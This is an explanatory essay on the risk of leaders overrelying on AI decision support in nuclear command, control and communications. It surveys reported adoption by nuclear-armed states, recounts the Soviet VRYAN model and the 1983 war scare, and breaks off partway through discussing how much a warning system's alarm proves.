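# AI decision support and the risk of overreliance in strategic nuclear decisions

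## What strategic decision support systems are and which are in use

A strategic decision support system is software that collects, combines or interprets information to help leaders judge strategic threats and choose responses. When leaders suspect a nuclear attack, they still decide whether it is real and how to respond, but the software influences both decisions because leaders can see almost nothing of a distant missile field firsthand. Satellites, radars and intelligence officers supply the information, and computers sort much of it before anyone briefs the leaders.

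Governments used decision support software long before the current wave of AI. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security service, ran VRYAN, a computer model meant to warn when the Soviet Union had become vulnerable to a US first strike. The software has since become far more capable, and militaries want to use it much more widely.

### From sensor to decision

Every nuclear-armed state needs a way to learn of an attack, carry orders to its forces and make sure that nothing fires without an order. Specialists call the people, procedures, sensors and networks that do this nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The American system has more than 250 component programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists in nuclear policy and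 AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, lists the five functions that US doctrine assigns to nuclear command: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force management and force direction. Decision support belongs to the first three. Force management covers the upkeep and assignment of weapons, and force direction covers the transmission and execution of orders.

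Suppose a satellite detects the heat of a rocket motor over a rival's territory, and radars pick up an object some minutes later. Slower reports also arrive, such as photographs of submarine bases, intercepted radio traffic or an agent's account of activity at a ministry. In the fusion step, software matches these streams to determine, for example, whether the heat source and the radar track belong to the same missile. In the assessment step, an officer, an analyst or a program judges whether the fused picture shows a test, a satellite launch, a faulty sensor or an attack. Planners turn the assessment into options, drawing on war plans they wrote in peacetime to save minutes in a crisis, and senior commanders brief the leader.

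Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, described the last step, advising the president, in written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee. He wrote that the advice would probably cover the president's objectives, the posture of the forces, the consequences of using or not using them, and the effect on the vital interests of the United States and its allies.

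Software can be used at every step before the decision, and its influence is harder to see in the later steps. A radar operator can question a single track, but a president reading a one-page assessment cannot easily tell which sentences came from a sensor, an analyst or a model.

Interpretation can also enter at a very early stage. In 1983 a Soviet warning satellite produced a false alarm, and the screen in front of the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, flashed "launch" and "missile strike", but the satellite had measured a flash of light. In *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green observed that displaying the measurement itself would have been more transparent but would have left the officer one more step of interpretation to do under pressure.

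The time available for all this varies enormously. Shanahan speaks of minutes in some scenarios and of days or weeks in others.

### Warning, stability and escalation

Tactical warning is the detection of an attack already under way, such as missiles in flight. Strategic warning is a judgement, before any launch, that an adversary is preparing or likely to attack. The two tasks make very different demands on software. A missile in flight gives off heat and reflects radar waves, and engineers can compare a new signal with records of earlier launches. Strategic warning concerns intentions, and Horowitz and colleagues point out that the adversary's leaders may still be undecided when analysts have to say whether they will attack.

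The importance of a warning depends on what a state could still do if it waited. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. When both sides have this capability, neither can disarm the other by striking first. The economist Thomas Schelling defined a stable nuclear balance in those terms in 1960. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis.

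A state that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear first strike has a reason to react fast. Under a policy of launch on warning, it fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before the incoming warheads land. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), classes this posture and the closely related launch under attack as destabilising, and treats both as steps that a threatened state may take to preserve deterrence. A state that launches on warning cannot wait for an explosion to confirm the alarm, so an error in the warning can lead to a mistaken launch. Ballistic missiles on high alert could be launched this quickly. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, estimate that these missiles carried 2,100 to 2,200 warheads in January 2026, nearly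 all of them Russian or American.

War can also result from acts that nobody meant as escalation. In accidental escalation, a state commits an escalatory act unintentionally, through a technical malfunction, human error or loose control over its forces. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but doesn't know that it is crossing an adversary's red line. For example, a government that disperses its mobile missiles as a precaution, based on a computer's estimate, may escalate inadvertently if its rival thinks it is preparing to strike. Decision support mostly affects cases like this, in which people act deliberately but misunderstand the situation. A launch in response to a false alarm doesn't fit either definition neatly, because the leader who orders it knows that it crosses a red line but believes the other side crossed one first.

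### What decision support is not

A warning sensor takes measurements, and a decision support system suggests what they may mean or how people might respond. One console can do both, as Petrov's did, but the two functions fail in different ways. A sensor can miss an event or produce noisy data, while an interpretation can be wrong even when every sensor works.

Automated launch systems differ from decision support, which can change what the person with launch authority believes but does not transfer that authority. The best-known example is Perimeter, a Soviet "dead hand" system that Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct from interviews with former Soviet officers. Once leaders had switched it on in a crisis, light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would monitor Soviet soil for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system would check for communications with the General Staff,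 and if no order to halt came within a set period of between 15 minutes and an hour, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. Those officers could then launch rockets that broadcast launch codes to the missile silos. Some former officials say that the Soviet Union studied or perhaps developed such a system but never deployed it, while others say that it was active but leave unclear how much of it was automated. Even in the fullest account, a human made the final decision, but the system would have transferred the authority to make it.

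### Rules, learning and language

Writers on the subject use "AI" for at least three kinds of software. Rule-based systems, the first kind, follow if-then instructions written by human experts. Airliner autopilots work this way, as does much of the automation that nuclear forces have used for decades. These systems can be very reliable in predictable settings but often do badly in situations the experts did not foresee.

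Machine-learning systems find patterns in data and can catch things for which nobody has written a rule. A developer might train one to pick out missile launchers in satellite images or to flag unusual readings in early-warning data. These systems need a great deal of data and can fail when real conditions differ from those in training. An adversary can also fool them by tampering with the inputs or the training data. Even specialists often cannot explain why a system produced a particular output.

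Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are machine-learning systems that generate text. They could summarise overnight intelligence, draft options or recommend one. These tasks are closer to the leader's own than classifying radar tracks is. Language models can also produce fluent text that is false. Shanahan judged the models of 2025 too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis in support of nuclear decisions.

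### The 2019 claim

Horowitz and colleagues argued that overreliance on decision support systems could undermine nuclear stability, although the systems are not inherently destabilising. Overreliance means giving a system's output more weight than its accuracy in the case at hand justifies. They added that the danger may grow if leaders and their advisers come to see AI as a cure for the incomplete data and inadequate analysis that have long hampered national defence.

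How much the risk of overreliance matters in practice depends on which decision support systems nuclear-armed states use, and secrecy makes that hard to establish.

### What is known about adoption

Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI and machine learning now contribute to the development and operation of many NC3 systems. They report a general assumption that the software mostly does background work, such as predicting when equipment will need repair, running simulators for training and helping to monitor nuclear forces day to day, and that it has little part in choosing targets, advising leaders in a crisis or authorising a launch. That assumption is reasonable, but the systems are secret and nobody outside them has been able to check it.

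Well-informed people seem to contradict each other on the basic facts. In September 2025 Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state, including the United States, intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 or formal nuclear decision procedures. Three months earlier, the Federation of American Scientists had reported that parts of the American system already used AI, mainly for early warning and signals processing. Some of the conflict is over definitions, because the Federation counts rule-based programs as "classic AI", and much of what it describes is rule-based. But definitions don't explain all of it, because the Federation also reports that US commands have for years used narrow AI tools to process signals intelligence and early-warning data, both inside and outside the NC3 process.

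### The United States

The best-documented and least novel American use is in tactical early warning, where, according to the Federation of American Scientists, rule-based AI fuses data from several command centres. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the existing warning systems as semi-automated because they detect and track possible launches while human operators interpret the results. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, mention work on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3.

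Correll made a broader claim in a statement to Congress in March 2026, calling AI and machine learning "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help to analyse and interpret vast streams of data (quoted in Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). Correll is the officer in charge of the nuclear forces, so the statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is used only for maintenance. But it is also vague. Strategic Command does much more than warn of attack, and it is unclear from the phrase which data the software interprets and whether the results ever reach a president.

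Several projects that would extend AI's role in warning are planned or in development. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was building machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. The Northrop software would improve a sensor's output, while the Defense Innovation Unit's project, if it works, would be decision support in the full sense because the connections it found would be part of the assessment.

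Correll, the Stratcom commander, argued in August 2026 that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst spots them, but conceded that the United States is "not where we need to be yet" with new technology, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Programmes often fail to mature, and individual agencies and commands keep intelligence data to themselves. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop also noted that much of the American NC3 system is not modern enough to run AI in operations. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reported in August 2026 that the Air Force wants a single AI interface to its Minuteman III maintenance data, which is now spread across some 60 disconnected systems.

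*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) lists the wider range of reported American uses, drawn from official documents, technical journals and the press. They include diagnostics for NC3 equipment, maintenance and planning for the B-52 bomber, and OpenAI models at the national laboratories. Saalman describes them as areas where AI "may have been and are being integrated", so the list mixes confirmed uses with likely ones. Most have little to do with judging whether an attack is coming.

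The most alarming and most speculative account is the journalist Daniel Boguslaw's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (The New Republic, 2026). It argues that AI is moving into "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or pre-emptive strikes to stop missiles before they take off. In his account, AI would help predict a nuclear launch and so prompt action against it. Boguslaw worked from government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements, which are good evidence of what officials want but weak evidence of what they have running. If Boguslaw is right, the software is moving into strategic warning, where it would have to infer intentions.

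The Federation of American Scientists found that it is unclear from public reporting whether language models have any role in American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). US agencies were already piloting such models for other work in 2025.

Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that the Pentagon's use of AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes an "AI-first" approach that covers battle management and decision support, starting with campaign planning. During the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly shortened the process.

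None of this was designed as nuclear decision support, but it may end up serving that purpose. Shanahan warns that conventional sensors, intelligence tools and planning software all contribute to the information leaders would use to make a nuclear decision, and that those leaders may not know AI helped produce it. SIPRI (2025) adds that military AI outside the nuclear forces can shorten the time for decisions, and that opaque recommendations from a decision support system can bias a commander towards acting. The division between nuclear and general military AI therefore describes budgets and programmes much better than it describes where information goes.

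### Russia

Little is publicly known about Russian practice, and much of that is old. In 2014 Russia opened the National Defense Control Center in Moscow, and one of its main functions is to combine information for both conventional and nuclear operations. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that the government was investing heavily in AI, partly to analyse the large quantities of data sent to the centre and other agencies. They also noted that Russian leaders saw their country as increasingly insecure and that the military was giving more thought to the merits of striking first.

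A fusion centre with nuclear duties and AI funding is an obvious place for a strategic decision support system, but this does not show that any model there estimates the likelihood of an American attack. In May 2026 Russia assured the other parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear affairs. Russia could keep to that assurance while using almost any amount of software in the steps before the decision.

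### China

China has published more about its nuclear principles than about how its command system works. In a November 2025 white paper, the government mentions building capabilities in strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response. Saalman's description of the command structure relies largely on a 2024 study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research body. According to that study, nuclear authority rests with the Central Military Commission, the top military leadership, which would most likely send orders straight to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. The leadership receives information from a growing network of sensors that reportedly includes over-the-horizon radars, warning satellites and radars for detecting low-flying cruise missiles.

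Saalman writes that AI "would ostensibly" help China's missile force sift all this data and pass on timely analysis, which describes a possible use, not a confirmed one. Saalman also lists AI for decision-making and situational awareness in Chinese radars, early-warning platforms and bombers, relying mainly on technical, media and industry reports. These components are not evidence of a system that advises the Central Military Commission on whether to expect an attack. Kristensen and Korda describe the early-warning system they would serve as still under development, and think that the vast majority of China's roughly 620 warheads are stored away from their missiles.

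China's reasons for wanting AI decision support are easier to document than the systems it has. Chinese officials worry that their forces would fail to notice a sudden disarming strike, and Horowitz and colleagues gave this as one reason for China's heavy investment in AI-enabled decision support as of 2019. Some Chinese scholars also expect AI to reduce tensions. Researchers at Tsinghua University argued in 2018 that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when nuclear rivals distrust each other and struggle to guess each other's intentions. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, found that the latest Chinese and American AI policies do not address the role of AI in NC3, and could not tell whether this reflected inattention or deliberate ambiguity.

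### India and the other nuclear-armed states

India's official statements on AI and nuclear matters mostly concern civil power plants or theoretical applications. Saalman found signs of AI in the manufacture of nuclear-capable missiles such as the Agni and Prithvi, and in the management systems of new warships, including nuclear vessels. India also has language models and AI that evaluates threat patterns, but the reported military uses centre on border incursions, terrorism and conventional warfare. A threat-evaluation tool could one day inform a nuclear decision, but no public evidence so far links one to India's nuclear command.

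The record is even sparser for Britain, France, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. SIPRI (2024) found that all nine nuclear-armed states had shown interest in bringing advanced AI into their militaries, and that some had made it a strategic priority. This general interest is not evidence that any of these five states uses AI to judge whether a nuclear attack is on its way.

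## The Soviet VRYAN model and the war scare of 1983

The KGB's VRYAN is the only documented case of a state using a computer model to warn its leaders that a nuclear attack was becoming more likely. By late 1983, relations between the superpowers were probably at their worst in 20 years. Some historians think the model and the related spying helped bring the Soviet Union close to starting a nuclear war by mistake that November. Others think Soviet leaders never expected an attack and that the computing was too immature to have convinced them otherwise.

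The VRYAN model had almost the same name as a much larger intelligence programme, RYaN. VRYAN abbreviates the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", and RYaN omits "surprise". The evidence about the model and the programme comes from different sources and differs in quality, though many writers treat them as one thing.

Most public information about the model comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, partly to find out why US analysts had dismissed the scare as propaganda. The government declassified the report in 2015 with many passages blacked out, including details of who had described the model. The board never saw the individual data that went into the model.

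### Why the KGB built it

In the late 1970s the KGB told the Politburo, the small group of party leaders who governed the Soviet Union, that it could not assess the strategic balance without a computer model. Western technical progress and increasingly complex relations with the United States had made the balance harder to assess. The Politburo approved, and by the board's account the model went into service in 1979. It measured the "correlation of forces", Soviet strategists' term for a comparison of the two sides' economic and political strength as well as their weapons.

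Soviet leaders had reasons to want early warning. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) points out that the top commanders of the 1980s had come of age during the Second World War and had seen the results of Germany's surprise attack in 1941. Soviet nuclear forces were also vulnerable. The bombers would have needed many hours or even days to prepare, and only 15 to 18 per cent of the missile submarines were normally at sea.

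By 1983, new radars and satellites had raised the Soviet Union's warning time for an attack by land-based American missiles from about 13 minutes to about 30. But Soviet planners calculated that the Pershing II missiles due in West Germany at the end of that year would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. They overestimated the missile's range, which Warsaw Pact sources gave as 2,500 kilometres. The board put it at 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases.

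### What the score measured

Military and economic specialists built the model around a database of 40,000 weighted elements. These reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

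The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, though they would have preferred the margin at 70. They treated 40 as critical. If the score fell below that, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The KGB was at first somewhat optimistic that technical progress would raise the score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. The Politburo reportedly received the results monthly.

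A low score was alarming only because the KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The model, as the board described it, measured relative strength and did not test that assumption. The analysts inferred the danger of war from the result. A weakening Soviet economy could therefore bring the warning closer even if American plans had not changed.

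A low VRYAN score may have accurately described Soviet vulnerability, even if it was a poor guide to whether an attack was coming. American analysts later ran simulations that approximated VRYAN. The results suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives.

It is unclear what would have happened if the score had dropped below 40. The declassified text includes a statement that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of such a drop, but censors removed the words before it, so nobody outside government can tell who made the claim or how firmly. The board found no apparent link between the model and military operational plans, and no evidence that the Politburo drew up contingency plans based on the results. By 1984 the score was well below the level that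 the KGB's experts considered safe, and the Soviet Union had not attacked in response.

The board knew that some readers would find it absurd for a government to put much faith in such a model. It pointed out that almost all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers. A model that was presented as scientific and reduced a confusing strategic balance to a number may therefore have had a lot of credibility with them. This is plausible, but it is a guess about psychology. Their training might equally have led them to question where the 40,000 weights came from.

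### A list of 292 signs

The wider programme, RYaN, looked for more direct evidence. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then chairman of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He made strategic military intelligence the KGB's top priority. A special institute had until November to work out what officers abroad should collect. It asked for more time but did not get it, and some field officers thought the rush had produced badly conceived instructions.

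Over the next five years the instructions grew into a catalogue. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents translated files from the Stasi, the East German security ministry, which worked with the KGB on RYaN. By May 1986 the catalogue listed 292 indicators across politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Observers were to watch the White House car park and note whether officials suddenly left dinners and receptions. They were also to look for blood drives, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. The East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of the 292 indicators to some degree.

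Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, argues in the same collection that the two services relied on signs an observer could see and count because neither had an agent who could report an American decision to attack. Some of the signs on the list mirrored the Warsaw Pact's own preparations for war. They suited an age when countries needed weeks to mobilise, but a third of American strategic nuclear forces were on permanent alert and the rest could be ready at short notice. The United States could therefore have attacked without first taking steps on the list such as slaughtering cattle.

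The KGB and the Stasi both had well-placed agents at NATO headquarters, who gave them detailed knowledge of how the alliance planned to detect a Warsaw Pact attack and defend against it. This knowledge could have reassured them, but they decided that NATO's crisis procedures would work equally well for launching an attack.

The 292 indicators were different from the model's 40,000 weighted elements. Fischer found no sign that the KGB or the Stasi had ranked the indicators, given them numerical weights, or set a total at which they would conclude that war was coming. The board wrote that even innocuous field reports went into "the data base", but it did not explain whether or how they changed the score.

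The East Germans had doubts about both the indicators and the computing. Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch, later called RYaN a burdensome waste of time. After talks with the KGB in August 1984, he wrote that someone had to keep checking whether developments really amounted to a crisis. He also remarked that the Soviets had a history of not carrying out their plans for using computers. At those talks, the KGB's Lev Shapkin worried about being deceived and wanted the indicators revised. Wolf's minister, Erich Mielke, thought an early version of the indicator list was too narrow.

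Some officials in Moscow were wary too. Miles cites Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, who noted that American computers had reported flocks of geese and forest fires as Soviet attacks. Zagladin thought the Soviet government should be just as sceptical of any such system built by its own scientists. Despite such doubts, the Stasi went on to build its own warning centre, and the KGB did not close RYaN until late 1991.

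### How the reporting fed itself

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain and defected in 1985, described RYaN as a vicious circle. It started with an order that required the KGB's London station to report every two weeks from February 1983, whether or not it had learned anything new. He said officers also had to pass on alarming information even if they did not believe it. According to the board, none of the London officers who concentrated on this work thought an attack was close, and two of them complained to the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken, but the officers still sent what they could find.

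The reports did not mention their doubts. KGB officers customarily sent field reports without naming specific sources, and the London station sent ambiguous information without clarifying it. In March 1984 the station took a story from a British newspaper about a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent a second urgent message that month after hearing a BBC report. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because Moscow had asked for evidence of blood drives.

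Headquarters then treated the reports as confirmation. In March 1984 it praised the London station and singled out the blood donor story as especially interesting. It also sent the station some of its own conclusions, including one that a NATO plan to improve crisis communications was a significant sign of preparations for a sudden attack. It asked for more reports and told the station to watch banks, slaughterhouses and post offices. The board concluded that the leaders' anxiety was producing more reports, which made the leaders more anxious.

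More reports could not correct the error, because Moscow had chosen what its officers looked for and the officers had little reason to send anything reassuring. Ten alarming cables written to satisfy the same request are much weaker evidence than ten independent observations. The two London officers who complained seem to have understood this. They thought their own station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow.

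The evidence for the loop is vivid, but much of it comes from one station, and the best examples date from the spring of 1984, several months after the supposed peak of the crisis. Reporting was also less regular than the orders required. The London station often failed to send its fortnightly report, and Moscow had to keep reminding it.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual exercise to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the scenario, wars between the superpowers' allies in the Middle East had drawn in the Soviet Union and the United States, and Soviet troops had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland, Norway and finally West Germany. NATO responded with limited nuclear strikes on cities in eastern Europe and, when these failed to stop the advance, with an all-out attack.

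Soviet intelligence watched this exercise every year, but in 1983 NATO tested new procedures for sending release orders and moved its forces, on paper, from normal readiness through several stages of alert. In earlier years the forces had stayed at a general alert throughout. Soviet planners had long expected a real attack to begin under cover of an exercise, and their own war plans provided for a pre-emptive strike in that situation.

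The Soviet military reaction was unusually large. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in previous years. The air force suspended all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told KGB stations in western Europe to report on the increased alert at American bases and to check for signs of an attack. Gordievsky later said there had been no such alert.

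Leonard Perroots, then the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed that Soviet air units had raised their readiness but advised against raising American readiness in response. This decision may have prevented an accidental war, according to The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*. The board called the decision fortunate but ill-informed, because Perroots knew nothing of the Soviet fears. The Soviet alert was over by 11 November.

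### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack?

The Nation's *Standing on the Brink*, a review of a book on the crisis by the British historian Taylor Downing, describes the danger on those nights as the greatest since the Cuban missile crisis. The board was more cautious. It had little doubt that the exercise had worried the Soviets, and it thought at least some of their forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. But it found it hard to judge how worried they were, and it acknowledged that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war. The board suspected the mixed Soviet response reflected real uncertainty in Moscow about what NATO was doing.

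Miles argues that no such uncertainty reached the Soviet leadership. The East German military knew the exercise's script in advance and told its leaders that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. In later interviews, one Soviet official after another denied that anyone had expected a nuclear attack. Nobody has found the telegram that Gordievsky said he saw.

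Miles also points to the satellite false alarm that Petrov dismissed on 26 September 1983. Miles writes that the General Staff accepted Petrov's judgement at once, which seems odd if it expected an attack at any moment. But this argument depends on what the General Staff knew, and according to The Conversation's article, Petrov did not tell his superiors.

He also argues that if Soviet commanders had feared a surprise attack, they would hardly have lifted their alert on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear weapons. But the board reported that the suspension of flights lasted until 10 November, which would weaken his argument.

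The interviews also have a weakness, because former officials have reasons to remember themselves as calm. Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior general, said in 1991 that Gordievsky had made up the story to improve his standing in the West and that the General Staff had not considered war imminent. But the board had a 1984 report in which Akhromeyev used the word "imminent" and compared the situation in Europe to the weeks before the German invasion of 1941.

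Andropov's beliefs are just as hard to determine. In 1981, he told the KGB that the United States was preparing for war. That same year, he told Mielke in private that the Americans were not willing to start a war and wanted superiority so that they could win without fighting, though he added, "Maybe I am wrong."

Miles has better evidence than the board on whether Soviet leaders thought in November 1983 that NATO was about to attack. The board relied heavily on Western intelligence and defectors, while Miles used the records of the Warsaw Pact states. The question is still open, because the KGB's archives are closed to scholars and no RYaN report from that month has come to light. The board is more convincing on the years around the exercise, when the Soviet Union shortened the launch times of its submarines, kept soldiers back from the harvest and rehearsed its response to a surprise attack.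 Miles denies that Soviet leaders mistook this exercise for an attack or considered striking first, but not that they were afraid of American superiority.

### Was the model ready?

Downing also claims that RYaN persuaded the KGB and the political leadership to put Soviet nuclear forces on maximum alert. Miles considers this impossible because RYaN was still a research project in 1983. It was based at a KGB research institute, where staff were still debating which signs to include. Barely a month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. As late as 1986, Warsaw Pact intelligence officials thought the technology needed significant improvement before leaders could base policy on it.

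This conflicts with the board's account of a model that had been running since 1979 and whose results went to the Politburo every month. One account may be wrong, or the two may describe different things. The Stasi files deal mostly with the catalogue of indicators and a planned computer system to process it, whereas the board's sources described a model of relative national strength. The KGB could have had a working model of the strategic balance years before it had a working system for processing indicators such as the number of cars outside the White House. Gordievsky also reported a large computer model of the correlation of forces, but placed it in the Ministry of Defence. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because so many names are missing from the board's report.

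Even if the board is right about the model, the case does not prove overreliance. Showing that leaders gave the score more weight than it deserved would require knowing how accurate it was and how much weight they gave it. Its accuracy is almost impossible to test, because the score was a ratio of strength, not a forecast that events could prove wrong. The board also admitted that it was "not clear" how far VRYAN drove the Politburo's thinking. The only score it reported dates from 1984, so the score that leaders might have seen during Able Archer is unknown.

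The evidence of dependence is stronger inside the KGB, which told the Soviet government that it could not judge the strategic balance without the software. In 1988 US intelligence agencies thought it possible that the model's results had added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. They also concluded that the demand for RYaN reporting had come from high-level political concern, and not from the intelligence services alone. Andropov and his colleagues were worried about American intentions before they saw a score of 45, and the loop between Moscow and London would have worked in much the same way without a computer. The model may have made the fear look more scientific, but nobody knows how much it added to that fear.

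The record shows that human involvement was a weak safeguard. People collected the reports, entered the data and would have made any decision to strike. Several of them, in London, East Berlin and Moscow, saw at the time what was wrong with the indicators or the computing. The London officers could best see how thin the evidence was, but they were ordered to send it anyway.

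## Estimating the chance of an attack and deciding when to raise the alarm

The VRYAN score was a ratio of national strength, so the KGB's analysts had to infer from it whether the United States was likely to attack. A modern strategic decision support system could estimate the probability of an attack directly. Engineers would need examples of what happens before a nuclear first strike to build such a system, and leaders would need to know how far to trust its alarms and how sure to be before acting on them.

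### No first strikes to learn from

No nuclear-armed state has launched a nuclear first strike against another. The only nuclear attacks, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, were bombing raids at the end of a long war against a country that had no nuclear weapons, so they provide very little evidence of how a surprise missile attack would begin. Horowitz and colleagues concluded that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent pre-emptive nuclear attack.

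Hand-written rules don't solve this, because the experts who write them may not know the signs of a coming attack either. The KGB had the same problem and based its list of warning signs partly on the Warsaw Pact's own preparations for war, so its officers watched slaughterhouses.

Developers have more data for training tactical warning software, because sensors have recorded many missile tests and space launches. These recordings show what a rocket looks like in flight, but most are of peacetime launches of one or a few rockets, and a large attack might look very different. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that developers would have to train a launch-warning algorithm on simulated data, which makes a hidden flaw more likely. A simulation reflects its designers' assumptions about how an attack would unfold, so a system that catches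 99% of simulated attacks could still miss a real attack that unfolds differently.

False alarms are easier to study, at least in peacetime, because every quiet day is an example of no attack. But peacetime data may not resemble crisis data. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, calls this difference one of the key challenges for AI in nuclear decisions. Nuclear crises are rare, and each depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved, so a system trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misread the signals. At least one Chinese analyst also worries about scarce training data, according to China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*.

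A single crisis would provide little evidence of how often a warning system raises false alarms. American forces spent 30 days at heightened alert during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the main case of its kind in the history compiled by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) in *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”*. By a rough calculation, a system that assessed the situation once a day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, would have about a one in five chance of getting through those 30 days without one. To show with 95% confidence that the daily rate in a crisis was below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 days without a false alarm, or more than eight years of continuous crisis.

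Even perfect surveillance would not show a state's intentions. Satellites can detect bombers dispersing and submarines leaving port. But as Horowitz and colleagues note, a state preparing a pre-emptive attack may look much like one preparing to launch under attack because it fears its rival will strike first.

This ambiguity also makes past crises poor training data. A supervised learning system needs labelled examples, so someone would have to label each past alert as preparation for an attack, preparation for defence or routine. Historians still disagree about what Soviet commanders were doing in November 1983, even though more than 40 years have passed and some of the Warsaw Pact's files are open.

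### What anomaly detection can add

Anomaly detection avoids part of the problem because it learns what is normal, from plentiful data on ordinary days, instead of what an attack looks like. Intelligence agencies could set automated alerts for specific events, much as antivirus software looks for the signatures of known malicious programs. They could also use unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without labelled examples, to flag unusual activity that matches no known signature.

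Software can do this with far more data than human analysts could read, and much faster. It might detect overnight that an unusual number of submarines had left port, or that a missile brigade's communications had changed. Horowitz and colleagues think such tools could help intelligence services follow the digital traces of military forces. They also think the tools could be stabilising if they reassured leaders that a rival was not preparing to attack, or made a surprise attack harder.

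Turning these flags into a probability of attack is much harder. A machine-learning system could at best report that some behaviour was unusual, and most unusual behaviour is not the start of a war. In May 2024, for example, China held military exercises around Taiwan shortly after the inauguration of President Lai Ching-te. Taiwan reported significant air and naval activity, and governments in the region watched for signs of escalation. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, uses the episode to caution that warnings can come before people understand what is happening. It would have been correct for an anomaly detector to flag the exercises, but someone would still have had to work out what they meant.

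An attack might also produce no anomaly, because a state that keeps part of its nuclear force permanently ready to fire doesn't need to do anything unusual before it strikes. Horowitz and colleagues consider this "bolt from the blue" the hardest case for any warning system. An absence of anomalies is therefore much less reassuring about this kind of attack than about attacks that need visible preparation.

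### How much an alarm proves

Suppose a system assesses the situation once a day. It raises the alarm 99% of the time when there is an attack and 0.1% of the time when there is none, which means about one false alarm every three years. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000. These figures are invented and favor the system.

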